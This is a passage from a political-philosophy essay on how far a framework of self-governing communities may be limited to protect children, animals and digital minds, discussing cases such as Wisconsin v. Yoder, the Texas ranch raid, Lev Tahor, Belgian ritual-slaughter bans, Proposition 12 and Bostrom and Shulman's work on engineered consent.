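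The ruling is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. Justice Byron White voted with the majority but wrote that he would have seen the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling. Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, notes that White also pointed out that many Amish children leave the faith as adults and have to make their way in the wider world. Burger responded that nobody had shown that such people become a burden on society, but people can stay off welfare and still have had a poor chance of leaving.

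Justice William Douglas dissented in part in Wisconsin v. Yoder because the court had weighed the interests of the parents and the state but not those of the children. Frieda Yoder had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her from high school, so Douglas agreed with the result for her father. Nobody had asked the other two children, Vernon and Barbara, for their views. Douglas wanted to hear from them first, since a child might wish to become a pianist or an oceanographer and permanently lose the chance. Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested that the children disagreed with their parents, but this is weak evidence of agreement because only one of the three had testified.

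Under Douglas's remedy, a judge would question a 14-year-old about defying her parents, who have spent 14 years shaping her answer and will take her home afterwards. A hearing can help a child who already dissents, but it does much less for one who has never encountered an alternative.

### How much education the exit right requires

Feinberg defended children's interests in a 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, which described rights that adults hold in trust for a child. A six-year-old cannot choose a career or a spouse, but her parents can violate her future right to choose by closing off the options before she is old enough to use them. The violation happens when they close off the options, although she will feel it only as an adult.

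The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing keeps every future open. A child who spends hours practising the violin cannot spend them on gymnastics, and a child raised with a little of every religion does not learn what it is like to grow up inside one. If Feinberg's right requires parents to maximise options, secular parents violate it as much as the Amish do, and a central authority could use it to judge every child's upbringing. It is more workable to read the right as owing children some minimum, but someone then has to decide what that minimum contains.

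William Galston, an American political theorist who defends wide toleration of traditional groups, argues that a meaningful right to exit requires knowledge of the alternatives, the capacity to assess them, freedom from brainwashing, and enough fitness for some other way of life to take part in it. He supports the *Yoder* decision and does not want the state to teach children to doubt their parents' faith. Some of his conditions would be much easier for an outsider to check than others. An inspector can test whether a 12-year-old can read, but there is no comparable test for brainwashing, and any examiner would have to start from an opinion about what an unmanipulated child would believe.

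In a St Andrews dissertation, De Vries defends a more demanding version of the exit right. He would let illiberal groups run their own affairs as long as their adult members can realistically leave, which he thinks requires five state measures, including money for some of those who leave and a compulsory education that supports independent choice. He adds that the state should forbid practices that severely harm children, but doubts that a commitment to individual freedom can justify this on its own. He is right to doubt it, because a girl whose relatives cut her genitals when she was six may still be able to leave at 18. To protect her, a thin framework needs a minimum standard of treatment in addition to the exit right.

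Okin argued in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that girls usually find it hardest to leave. In many traditional groups they get less schooling than their brothers, marry earlier, and learn that obedience is a virtue in women. Once they are mothers, leaving may mean losing their children. Zucker, drawing on Okin, adds that they may also lose property and ties with family and friends. The members with the most to complain about are thus the least able to leave, which also weakens their influence within the group, because elders can ignore a threat to leave from someone who plainly can't.

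Zucker criticizes both of the usual remedies. Jailing a woman's relatives may leave her poorer and more alone, while a bare right to exit helps her only if she gives up her family and community. Zucker proposes allowing degrees of exit, so that a woman could withdraw from one practice and remain a member, with the state removing barriers to welfare payments and legal aid. A 15-year-old could then refuse a marriage and keep her family. But this depends on elders tolerating partial dissent, and a framework that leaves membership rules to the community lets them expel her instead.

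### Whether people stay because they are content

Defenders of *Yoder* often point out that most Amish children stay. Sociologists commonly estimate that about 85 percent or more join the church as adults. The defenders argue that if the upbringing trapped children, more of them would leave once they were grown.

Suppose that a person leaves when

V(outside) − V(inside) > C,

where V(outside) is what she believes life elsewhere would be worth to her, V(inside) is what her present life is worth, and C is the cost of moving. Most people will stay if they love Amish life. They will also stay if leaving is ruinous, or if they have heard only bad things about the outside. The retention rate is the same in all three cases, which was Bader's complaint about the stability test.

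Some details of Amish life help to separate the explanations. The Amish baptise adults, usually in their late teens or early twenties, and shun people who break baptismal vows. A young person who leaves before baptism therefore escapes the harshest penalty, but most join anyway. Many Amish men have also moved from farming into construction, workshops and small businesses, and retention has not collapsed, which counts against the theory that people stay because they lack saleable skills.

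However, the sociologist Thomas Meyers reported in 1994 that in one Indiana Amish settlement, people who had gone to public schools left more often than those who had gone to Amish schools. They may have known more about the alternatives, or less strict parents may have been more likely to choose public schools. In Ohio, the strictest Amish churches tend to keep more of their children than the most relaxed ones. Stricter churches make the outside world less familiar and leaving harder, but their less committed families have also had decades to move to milder churches nearby.

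A cleaner test would change only C. A charity could offer housing and high-school equivalency courses to leavers in some settlements but not others, then compare how many people leave. Without such a trial, the pattern before baptism makes contentment a reasonable explanation for much of Amish retention. We can't infer the same about a sect that marries girls off at 14, before they have any comparable choice.

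### The raid on the Yearning for Zion Ranch

On March 29, 2008, the Texas child-protection department received a call alleging that a 16-year-old named Sarah was being physically and sexually abused at the Yearning for Zion Ranch. The ranch belonged to the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, the polygamous sect whose members also live in Bountiful. Five days later, officials and police entered the ranch at about 9 p.m., interviewed people through the night, then took all 468 children without a court order. The Texas Supreme Court's *In re Texas Department of Family and Protective Services* records that they never found Sarah. Investigators later linked the call to a woman in Colorado with a history of false reports.

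Texas law allows officials to keep children after such an emergency only if they pass a second test, at a hearing within 14 days. The judge must return a child unless the evidence would satisfy "a person of ordinary prudence and caution" that the child was in physical danger in the home, that the need for protection was urgent enough to require immediate removal, and that officials made reasonable efforts to avoid removal. The trial judge held one hearing for everyone, with scores of lawyers, and kept all the children in state custody. Thirty-eight mothers appealed on behalf of 126 children, at least 117 of them under 13.

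The department had found five girls who had become pregnant as minors. None was a child of these mothers, and there was no evidence that any lived in their households. In the appeals court ruling, which the legal blog Volokh Conspiracy reproduced at length, the judges said that the rest of the case depended on a "pervasive system of belief" that condoned underage marriage. The department argued that the whole ranch was one household, in which adults groomed boys to become abusers and girls to become victims. The judges answered that a belief puts nobody in physical danger until someone imposes it on a particular child. The department's own witnesses had conceded that members disagreed about the right age for marriage and that some families did not let their daughters marry as minors.

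On May 29 the Texas Supreme Court let this ruling stand, saying that removal "was not warranted" on the record before it. The court listed milder steps the trial judge could still take, such as ordering an alleged abuser out of a home or forbidding a parent to take a child out of the area. Three justices dissented in part and would have kept the adolescent girls in custody.

Later evidence supports the dissenters. The department reported in December 2008 that 12 of the 43 girls aged 12 to 17 taken from the ranch had entered marriages between the ages of 12 and 15. They made up 28 percent of the adolescent girls but under 3 percent of all the children taken. Prosecutors also used evidence seized in the raid to convict Warren Jeffs in 2011. The department was right about the abuse, but it should not have treated a baby boy as if he faced the same danger as a 14-year-old girl.

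### Lev Tahor and the problem of moving on

Lev Tahor is an extreme ultra-Orthodox Jewish sect that Shlomo Helbrans founded in Israel in the 1980s. The whole community kept moving, a problem that Texas did not face. In 2013 most of its Canadian members moved overnight from Quebec to Ontario, days before a Quebec judge ordered 14 of their children into foster care. Some families then fled to Guatemala. Jewish Press (2024) lists later stays in Mexico, Romania, Bosnia and Herzegovina and North Macedonia, and describes many of the moves as attempts to avoid legal oversight.

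Other countries had produced a good deal of evidence by the time Guatemala acted. In 2017 the sect's leaders arranged for a 12-year-old girl to marry an 18-year-old member. Later, when the girl and her brother were with their mother in New York, three brothers from the sect kidnapped both children at night and smuggled them into Mexico, intending to return the girl, then 14, to her husband. OCCRP's *Lev Tahor Leaders Sentenced for Child Kidnapping and Sex Trafficking* (2024) reports that an American court gave the men long prison terms.

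In November 2024 Guatemalan prosecutors received a complaint of rape, forced pregnancy and mistreatment of minors at the Lev Tahor sect's compound in Oratorio. Police and soldiers raided it on December 20 and took 160 minors and 40 women into protective custody, according to ABC News' *Guatemala authorities raid ultra-orthodox Jewish sect's compound after report of abuse*. They also found what they suspected were the bones of a child. A prosecutor quoted in Reuters' *Guatemalan authorities rescue 160 children from Jewish Lev Tahor sect* (2024) said the complainants' statements and medical examinations had established forms of human trafficking. Guatemala's child-protection law allows a judge to place children in temporary shelter when someone threatens or violates their rights. That test is looser than the one in Texas, but the Guatemalan prosecutors had complainants who said they had suffered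 or seen the abuse, while the Texas investigation had begun with a caller nobody could find.

The New Arab's *Guatemalan authorities rescue 160 children from extremist Jewish sect* (2024) reports that members of the sect tried to take the children back from the care centre. Months later, about 140 children were still in state care while the courts worked through more than 100 separate custody trials, according to Ynetnews' *‘Hostages’ in Guatemala*. Much of that account comes from Orit Cohen, an Israeli woman trying to free her nieces and nephews. She objects to having to prove each parent unfit because, she says, the adults rotate control of the children and any of them may abuse any child. If she is right, Lev Tahor fits the theory that Texas judges rejected, that a whole settlement can be one dangerous household. But only evidence about particular families can show whether she is right,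 and gathering it requires the slow individual hearings she objects to.

Members outside custody could still move. In 2025 Colombia's immigration agency held a group of them for a week and flew them to New York, where child-protection officials were to take charge of the children (*Colombia expels members of ultra-Orthodox Jewish sect Lev Tahor*). A thin framework of many communities would make it easier for such groups to keep moving, since it mainly guarantees that people may go elsewhere and live as they like. Each host community would see only a few months of a family's life and have no earlier records. To enforce even a narrow rule against child abuse, the central authority would need records that follow children across borders and some power to stop adults from moving them during an investigation. That power would limit the adults' right to leave in order to protect children who cannot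 yet exercise their own.

### Storybooks, vaccines and religious schools

American law has recently become more protective of parents where the state wants to influence what children believe. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, objected to storybooks with gay and transgender characters that teachers used with young children. The school board would not let them opt their children out. The Supreme Court sided with the parents and held that *Yoder* applies beyond the Amish. If a policy substantially interferes with a child's religious development, judges must apply strict scrutiny, even if the policy treats all religions alike. The government must then show that the policy is narrowly designed to serve an interest of the highest order. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that children of different faiths learn to live together in public schools, and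 that this requires exposing them to ideas their parents reject.

Amish schools in New York tried to extend the ruling to vaccination. The state had ended its religious exemption from school vaccine requirements in 2019, during the worst American measles outbreak in more than 25 years. It later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. The schools lost, but in December 2025 the Supreme Court told the federal appeals court for New York to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud* (Religion Clause, *Supreme Court Remands Amish Parents' Challenge to Ending of Religious Exemptions*, 2025).

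The Second Circuit reached the same result in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026). The Amish parents argued that vaccination is a heavier burden than an unwelcome lesson, because parents can answer a lesson at home but nobody can undo a vaccination. The judges replied that the test in *Mahmoud* depends on the kind of burden a law imposes, and that a vaccine rule does not control what children learn or make them affirm any belief. The parents also said that their small, remote settlements posed little risk to others. But nearly all Amish pupils were unvaccinated, so their schools were the kind of cluster that had worried legislators. In the 2018–19 outbreak, city officials traced 44 measles cases to one child with a religious exemption.

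Fines can grow much larger even when the rule stays the same. New York may charge up to $2,000 for each day that each unvaccinated pupil attends. At Dygert Road School, officials counted 26 pupils for one day each, for a total of $52,000. If they had counted every day of a 180-day school year after the 14-day grace period, the maximum would have been more than $8.6 million. The parents may teach their children at home without vaccinating them, but they consider learning in a group vital to a child's spiritual development.

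The schools have since petitioned the Supreme Court again, asking it to exempt them from the law, not to strike it down (Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026)). On December 3, 2026, the court turned down a Maine father's emergency request for a religious exemption for his son. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted the request (NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026)).

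Under current law, an American state has more freedom to require a vaccine than to make a young child listen to a story. This is sensible because measles spreads to other people's children, which is a clear case of spillover. But it is awkward for a thin framework, because the exit right depends on information about other ways of life, which *Mahmoud* lets religious parents resist, while vaccination does nothing for that right.

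Religious schools in New York raise the same difficulty. State law requires private schools to provide instruction substantially equivalent to that in public schools. In 2015 former pupils, parents and teachers complained that dozens of Hasidic schools, called yeshivas, taught boys very little English, mathematics or science. City officials took until 2023 to finish reviewing the schools, and found that 18 fell short. New York's highest court upheld the state's enforcement regulations in June 2025, but a month earlier, after lobbying by Hasidic leaders, legislators had loosened the standard and delayed full compliance until the 2030s. The lobbying is an example of the elite influence that Kukathas warned about, and the boys it affected could not vote.

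### From informing children to entering homes

Nozick said only that "in some way it must be ensured" that children learn the range of alternatives in the world. Alexander's compulsory class is one way to ensure this. The class requires several further powers, though it sounds like a small addition to the exit right.

Officials need compulsory birth registration, and a way to find families who don't register, to know which children exist. Someone must write a curriculum and decide how favourably to describe each community, including those that the child's parents regard as damned. Inspectors must check that the lessons take place and that children understand them. If parents may be frightening children out of asking to leave, an official has to speak to each child alone, possibly at home. Officials can fine those who refuse, though fines may close a school and drive its pupils into home teaching,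 where inspectors can see less, and the last sanction is to remove the child from the family.

*Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, a post on the libertarian blog Natural Rights Libertarian, proposes a way to avoid all this. Communities have to trade, so parents already have reason to teach useful skills. If parents fail badly, the child can sue them or the community's leaders for damages after growing up. The state then needs only a court to consider one actual injury and one family's circumstances. The threat of damages could improve schooling without inspectors. But it does little for Meliha, who has never heard of the court, and Okin's argument suggests that girls would bring the fewest claims. A judgment at 25 also doesn't restore the years of schooling lost between six and 16.

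Kukathas would refuse even the first step. He concedes that his order leaves vulnerable people, "and particularly children, at the mercy of their groups", and that parents in it could have their daughters' genitals cut. Baccarini and Perhat trace this to his unwillingness to let any state decide what is morally right among people with different standards. The Texas raid supports his caution, since officials with good motives took hundreds of children because of a false call and a theory about the community's beliefs. But some girls on the ranch were already wives, which shows how leaving a community alone can harm children. A state can ban sex with children without ranking ways of life, and the Texas judges had powers to enforce such a ban without removing every child from the ranch.

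The case for removing a child is much weaker when the parents' only offence is keeping her ignorant. Suppose loving parents keep their healthy daughter from the government's weekly class and pay every fine. Alexander's rule works for her only if officials are ultimately willing to take her away, or at least to bring her to the class by force. Under the Texas standard, which requires an urgent physical danger, she would stay at home.

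## Religious slaughter, pig farming and minimum standards for animals

Children in closed communities may eventually leave, but farm animals never will. In Nozick's thought experiment, only rational creatures can imagine a better world and move to it, so the bidding that protects people from exploitation does not protect pigs. Nozick thought that animals matter, and elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he concluded that what Americans gain from eating them does not justify the practice. Yet he gave the central authority no task concerning animals.

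Animals cannot consent, leave or vote, so people have to decide for them, and communities disagree about what they owe animals. Two Belgian regions and California have passed rules meant to reduce the suffering of livestock. The Belgian rules forbid a method of slaughter within each region, while California's rules also control what shops there may sell.

### Stunning before slaughter in Belgium

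A Belgian law of 1986 required slaughterers to make an animal unconscious before killing it, but exempted slaughter prescribed by a religious rite. Control over animal welfare passed from the national government to the regions in 2014. Flanders ended the exemption in January 2019 and Wallonia did so that September. No member of either regional parliament voted against the change. Brussels kept the exemption. In Flanders an offender can go to prison for up to five years.

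The legislators thought they had found a compromise. Jewish and Muslim rites both require that the animal be healthy when the slaughterer cuts its throat and that it die from blood loss. Many common methods of stunning damage the brain or kill the animal. The decrees therefore required *reversible* stunning for religious slaughter. One such method is electronarcosis, in which an electric current briefly makes the animal unconscious. If nobody cuts its throat, it wakes up unharmed, so the cut alone causes its death. The technique was not ready for cattle, so for the time being slaughterers could stun them immediately after the cut.

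Some believers rejected the compromise. In *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024), Jewish applicants told the European Court of Human Rights that any stunning makes the meat non-kosher. Muslim applicants said that stunning was not a mere detail of the rite, and that the ban prevented them from keeping the rules of the Feast of Sacrifice. They could import meat, but it was scarcer and more expensive, and they had to trust a foreign slaughterer's reading of the rules. The government replied that Jews and Muslims disagree among themselves about reversible stunning. Reversible stunning fit the purpose that legislators saw in the rites but broke the rules as these applicants understood them.

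The case went first to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. EU law requires stunning, exempts religious slaughter in slaughterhouses, and lets member states adopt stricter rules. In *Judgment in Case C-336/19 Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België and Others* (2020), the court ruled, against the advice of its Advocate General, that a stricter rule could remove the exemption without violating religious freedom.

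The judges accepted that the Flemish decree limited religious freedom, but found that it left the essence of that freedom intact because it changed one aspect of ritual slaughter without forbidding the rite. Animal welfare was a legitimate goal, since the EU's treaties recognise animals as sentient beings, and stunning clearly served it. The limit was necessary because scientists agreed that stunning beforehand was the best way to reduce suffering at death. Finally, the judges weighed the gain for animals against the burden on believers. They counted in the decree's favour that the stunning was reversible, that European societies attached growing importance to animal welfare, and that believers could still buy meat from places that allowed unstunned slaughter.

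The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, had a harder problem because the European Convention on Human Rights, which it enforces, does not protect animals. The Convention also allows governments to limit religious practice only to protect public safety, public order, health, morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. The applicants argued that all of these grounds concern people.

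On February 13, 2024, the court ruled for the first time that animal welfare can count as part of "public morals" under the Convention's guarantee of religious freedom. It had already accepted a British ban on fox hunting as a protection of morals in a case about freedom of assembly. In the 2024 case, the court also said that ideas of morality change, and cited the large majorities in the two Belgian parliaments and similar laws in other countries as evidence that moral views on animal welfare had changed.

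The court then considered whether the ban was proportionate to that aim. It gave the legislators considerable room for judgment, because European countries disagree about ritual slaughter and because the dispute concerned relations between the state and religion. It found that they had consulted religious groups, vets and animal-welfare associations, and that two courts had already reviewed the ban in detail. It saw no serious reason to doubt the science or the finding that nothing milder would work as well. The applicants had not shown that suitable meat had become harder to obtain. All seven judges found no violation.

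One of them, Saadet Yüksel, agreed with the result but worried about the court's reasoning. She thought that by stressing that the legislators had chosen the mildest effective measure, the court risked deciding which parts of a rite believers can do without. The court had said it would not judge whether reversible stunning satisfied religious law, yet it counted the method's availability in the government's favour.

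Relying on public morals creates a larger problem. Graham Zellick, a British law professor, argues that it undermines the Convention's protection of religious practice, according to New Law Journal's *Strasbourg's silence on ritual slaughter sparks outrage* (2025). The argument has force because the court's evidence of morality was largely evidence of majority opinion. If Flemish voters had been indifferent to animals, the government would have had no ground to act, even though the sheep would have suffered the same pain. And if a large majority's moral convictions can justify limiting religious practice, people's distress at distant conduct can again become a reason for coercion, this time as a matter of public morals.

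The EU's judges did not need this step, because their treaties mention animals directly. A thin framework could also include an explicit rule on animal suffering. The rule would lengthen the text, but it would give the central authority less discretion than a general power to protect morals. The Strasbourg court set no minimum standard. It allowed Flanders to require stunning but did not oblige the Brussels region to do the same.

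### Pork from outside California

In 2018, 63 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which sets minimum conditions for egg-laying hens, calves kept for veal and breeding pigs. According to the California Department of Food and Agriculture's *Animal Care Producer Pork*, each sow must have at least 24 square feet of usable floor space and be able to lie down, stand up, extend her limbs and turn around. A typical gestation crate, the metal stall in which many farmers keep pregnant sows, measures about two feet by seven, or 14 square feet.

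The law bars the sale of whole cuts of pork from more closely confined sows or their offspring, wherever the animals lived. To supply California, a farm in Iowa needs a certificate of compliance, renewed every year. Anyone who sells illegal pork risks a $1,000 fine and up to 180 days in jail, according to The Washington Times (2023).

California imports almost all of its pork, and pork producers who challenged Proposition 12 put the state's share of national consumption at about 13 percent. The Center for Humane Economy, a campaign group that supports the law, says in *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026) that California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, together make up only 6 percent of the US market. Part of the gap may come from what each side counts, because Proposition 12 does not cover products such as hot dogs and pizza.

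The producers argued that California was unlawfully regulating farms in other states. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and judges have long inferred that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has passed no law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the producers five to four.

The producers had conceded that Proposition 12 treats Californian farmers and outsiders alike, but argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that the precedents they cited all concerned states that favoured their own businesses, and that virtually all state laws have effects beyond the state's borders. None of the nine justices accepted the producers' rule.

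The justices divided over a second argument. Under a 1970 precedent, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a court may strike down even an impartial law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The producers estimated that compliance would raise their costs by 9.2 percent, according to *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

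| Justices | Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against the benefits? | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let a lower court reconsider |

Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six thought judges could weigh such a burden against a law's benefits. The producers needed a majority to hold both views, but only four justices did.

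Gorsuch refused to weigh money against cruelty because he saw no common measure for them, so he left the choice to the people and their elected representatives. But only Californians voted, and most of the costs fell first on out-of-state businesses. Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained that California was imposing its moral preferences on the rest of the country. He warned that other states could copy the method to promote their own views on issues such as immigration and abortion (Howe 2023, *Court upholds California animal-welfare law*).

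Congress could still override the law, and the pork industry has pressed it to. On April 30, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that included the Save Our Bacon Act, which would have cancelled California's restriction on pork from other states. A Senate committee left the measure out of its version in September (Moynihan, 2026, *'If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market'*), and negotiators from both chambers left it out of the agreed text they released on December 6 (Cameron, 2026, *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*). Congress had yet to vote on the bill. Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) counts this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008 to override such state laws.

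An override would also have been a universal rule, since it would have required every state to admit goods that its voters consider cruel. The EU already has such a rule. Flanders may ban slaughter without stunning, but it may not block meat from other member states on the grounds that the animals were not stunned.

### Forbidding a practice or refusing its products

Refusing to buy looks well suited to a thin framework because it needs no central authority. California cannot close a barn in Iowa, and a farmer there can keep his crates and sell to someone else. The Center for a Humane Economy says that farms without gestation crates already produce more than 45 percent of American pork, about seven times what California and Massachusetts buy. Even if California alone buys 13 percent of American pork, these farms would produce more than three times that amount, although some may give each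 sow less than 24 square feet.

How much pressure a refusal puts on outsiders depends on the size of the market. Suppose that a farm must convert its whole herd in order to sell to the stricter community. Conversion pays if

s × p > c,

where *s* is the share of its pork that it sells there, *p* is the premium it earns on that share, and *c* is the added cost across all its pork. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who opposed the override, told Moynihan that he earns about 5 percent more for hogs he sells in California. If conversion really cost 9.2 percent, that premium would not cover it even for a farm that sold everything there. Maxwell's wish to keep the market suggests that his own costs are lower.

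The formula also assumes that the farm can sell unconverted pork elsewhere at the old price. A village that refuses crated pork barely changes that price. If most communities refuse it, the farmer has few other buyers, and the refusal works much like a ban. This could end a cruel practice without a universal rule, but Kavanaugh's warning applies here too. A large community could use the same method to make small ones follow its views on sex or religion.

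Refusing to admit a product also restricts people at home. More than a third of the Californians who voted on Proposition 12 opposed it, and they can't legally buy the cheaper pork in their own state either. The effect on a religious minority could be much worse. If Flanders had also been able to block imports, Jews there who eat only meat from animals slaughtered without stunning would have had to give up meat or move.

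Imports weaken the protection that the Flemish ban gives animals, because slaughterers elsewhere can kill just as many without stunning them. But imports also make the ban easier for believers to live with, and both European courts mentioned them when they found the ban proportionate. Belgium's Constitutional Court was more careful and said that laws elsewhere could play no part in judging the decree. If every region copied Flanders, there would be nowhere left to import from, so a ban that is proportionate in one region may be much harder to justify as a universal rule.

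### Strict rules for minorities

The Belgian applicants also accused the legislators of selective enforcement. They said that ritual slaughter accounts for a small part of the meat industry, and that legislators who cared about animals would have examined industrial production in good faith. The decrees exempt hunting, fishing and pest control. The government responded by listing other welfare measures the regions had adopted.

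The rules are uneven in how much suffering they allow. In 2004 the European Food Safety Authority, whose advice the Flemish legislators relied on, estimated that cattle may remain conscious for up to two minutes after the cut. EU law lets farmers keep a sow in an individual stall for the first four weeks after mating. These two kinds of suffering can't be compared exactly, but lawmakers who began with the longest and most widespread suffering would hardly start with ritual slaughter.

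The European Court of Human Rights rejected the comparison with hunters, saying that they kill wild animals in very different conditions and that the court's task was not to decide whether hunting is compatible with animal welfare. This is the weakest part of the judgment, because under the court's own test, whether two groups are comparable depends on the purpose of the rule, which here was to spare animals avoidable suffering. A badly shot deer can suffer as much as a sheep. The EU's judges had also said that hunting would lose its meaning if hunters had to stun the animal first, but the Jewish applicants said much the same about kosher slaughter.

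American judges have treated selective rules with more suspicion. In 1987 the city of Hialeah, Florida, banned animal sacrifice after a Santería church announced plans to open there. Its ordinances still allowed hunting, fishing, pest control and kosher slaughter. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), the Supreme Court struck down the ordinances because the city had pursued its stated goals of protecting public health and preventing cruelty almost entirely against one religion. The Belgian decrees are less extreme because they apply a general requirement to two faiths and make some allowance for both.

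Selective enforcement is evidence of unfairness to people, but it does not show that the animals feel no pain, and a sheep is no better off because pigs elsewhere suffer more. In "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Animals?" (2003), whose title adapts Okin's question about women, the philosopher Paula Casal argued that the usual defences of cultural and religious exemptions do not justify relaxing laws that protect animals. The comparison with Okin helps her case, because a woman may value the community that restricts her and lose something if outsiders break it up, while a sheep has no stake in the tradition that calls for its death.

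A defender of exemptions can reply that animals have no stake in cheap bacon either. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, Canadian political philosophers, accept this. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they propose treating domesticated animals as fellow citizens and wild animals as sovereign communities with a right to their territory. On this view, killing a healthy sheep for food is wrong even if it is stunned first. In later work on multiculturalism, they recognise that majorities use concern for animals to portray minorities as backward, but they would hold everyone to the same standard instead of exempting minorities. Their position fully answers the charge of selective enforcement, but it would end livestock farming in every community. It would also extend a ban on invading other communities to the forests where wild animals live.

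### How small an animal floor could be

Nearly every community would accept a ban on torturing animals for fun. Such a ban covers little because it exempts anyone who has another purpose, including a farmer who keeps sows in crates. Legislators usually go further and forbid "unnecessary" or "avoidable" suffering, and the majority then decides which purposes justify it. The Belgian parliaments called the pain of unstunned slaughter avoidable because another method existed. A sow's confinement is also avoidable, at an extra cost that producers themselves estimate at 9.2 percent. If cheaper pork justifies weeks or months in a crate, it is hard to see why a religious duty doesn't justify two minutes of pain.

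A more consistent minimum standard would set a threshold by how severe the suffering is and how long it lasts, regardless of the reason for it. The list of rules could still be short. One such rule would forbid keeping an animal for weeks in a space where it cannot turn around. Applying even this rule requires some judgment about evidence, because opponents of Proposition 12 argued that existing farming methods protect sows from attacks by other sows.

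Enforcement would be the larger difficulty. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and animals cannot report mistreatment. California can rely on certificates because farmers want to sell in its shops, but a central authority would also have to inspect farms in communities that sell nothing to outsiders. Relying on communities to refuse trade would avoid those inspections but would not help the animals on such farms.

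A consistent minimum standard can therefore be short, but it will have a large effect unless it permits most of what farmers now do. On the Center for a Humane Economy's figures, the rule about turning around could affect farms that produce roughly half of American pork, though it would not affect a kosher slaughterer in Antwerp.

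## Digital minds created inside a community

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may have experiences or interests of its own. Unlike farm animals, which cannot agree to their treatment, a digital mind might agree to anything, because whoever creates it may also decide what it wants.

Nozick ran into this problem while working out his imaginary worlds. A creator could imagine inhabitants who want above all to live in the world he has made, even though they are abject slaves in it. They may leave whenever they like, but no rival world can attract them, so they lack the protection from exploitation that other people get when worlds bid for them. Nozick therefore prohibited creators from imagining a world in such a way that it logically follows that its inhabitants most want to live there, or that they most want to live with a certain person and will do whatever he says.

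Nozick then had to widen the ban, because a creator who understood conditioning could leave the wants out of his description and give the inhabitants a past that would produce them. He excluded any description that the creator knows will cause such wants. He exempted creators who don't know, because they can't exploit an effect they are unaware of.

Nozick can close a loophole in his thought experiment by adding a condition, but a community that could build digital minds would be able to do what he forbids his creator to do. Its engineers wouldn't need to know where wants come from, because they could make many slightly different minds, delete those that ask to leave and copy those that don't. Customers could also select minds by renting the most obedient ones and ignoring the others. In that case, a population of willing slaves could arise without anybody planning it, and Nozick's exception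 for ignorance might excuse everyone involved. An official from UniGov could interview each of these minds in private and find none that wanted to leave.

### Consent and copying

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), by Bostrom and Shulman, then both researchers at the University of Oxford, lists many claims about how humans and digital minds might live together. They offer the list "very tentatively" and do not fully endorse it. One proposition is that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it is able to give it. Another is that such consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult, because it may be engineered consent, which is agreement obtained by designing or altering a mind so that it will agree.

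Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motivations. They propose that AIs able to judge should be likely to approve of having been created. Since a designer can also arrange that approval, they add that designers should try not to make minds that will probably lead wretched lives, whether or not those minds would approve. The second condition requires somebody to judge how well a mind's life is going without relying on what the mind says. Nozick tried to spare the central authority such judgments by letting people show their preferences by moving between communities.

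If digital minds don't complain, that is weak evidence that they are treated well. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill observe that many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Designers could, however, make digital minds that never complain and even enjoy servitude that might still be bad for them.

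Copying makes engineered consent more profitable. If only one mind in 1,000 would accept a very unpleasant job, an employer who needed 1,000 human workers would have to search among a million people or, more realistically, offer better terms. An employer of digital minds could find one willing worker and run 1,000 copies. All of them would consent, and the minds that refused would have no influence on the terms. Bostrom and Shulman warn that copying an unusually compliant individual could create "an enormous exploited underclass".

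*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes how copying could push wages down towards the cost of running the hardware. The bidding in Nozick's model depends on a limited number of candidates, because no employer will bid much for a worker if the next copy costs almost nothing. The owner of the hardware may also profit from erasing older minds and replacing them with newer ones, so that minds capable of very long lives exist only briefly.

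An exit right would be hard to apply even to a digital mind that wanted to leave. A program leaves when someone runs it on another computer, but the original stays behind unless someone also stops it. An outsider who copies a mind without its owner's permission might be rescuing it, or might be kidnapping it, as Bostrom and Shulman point out about software piracy.

Mass copying would affect outsiders too. If a community can create any number of minds that reliably support one cause, Bostrom and Shulman think a democracy must either regulate their creation or modify the principle of one person, one vote. They draw the same conclusion about a basic income paid to every individual. A thin framework in which communities vote on common rules might therefore need a rule on creating minds even if none of those minds ever suffered.

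### Inspecting private computers

Some victims might exist only in another mind's imagination. Bostrom and Shulman see nothing wrong with a contented digital actor playing a bereaved father, as human actors do. But the actor might prepare by modeling the father in such detail that the model is itself conscious and really grieves, while the actor feels fine. "Mind crime" is the abuse of conscious beings that an AI has created within its own mind. Bostrom and Shulman say that preventing it may require regulators to monitor and restrict harm within an AI's private thoughts. Mill held that freedom of thought should be absolute, but that is harder to accept if imagining cruelty can hurt someone.

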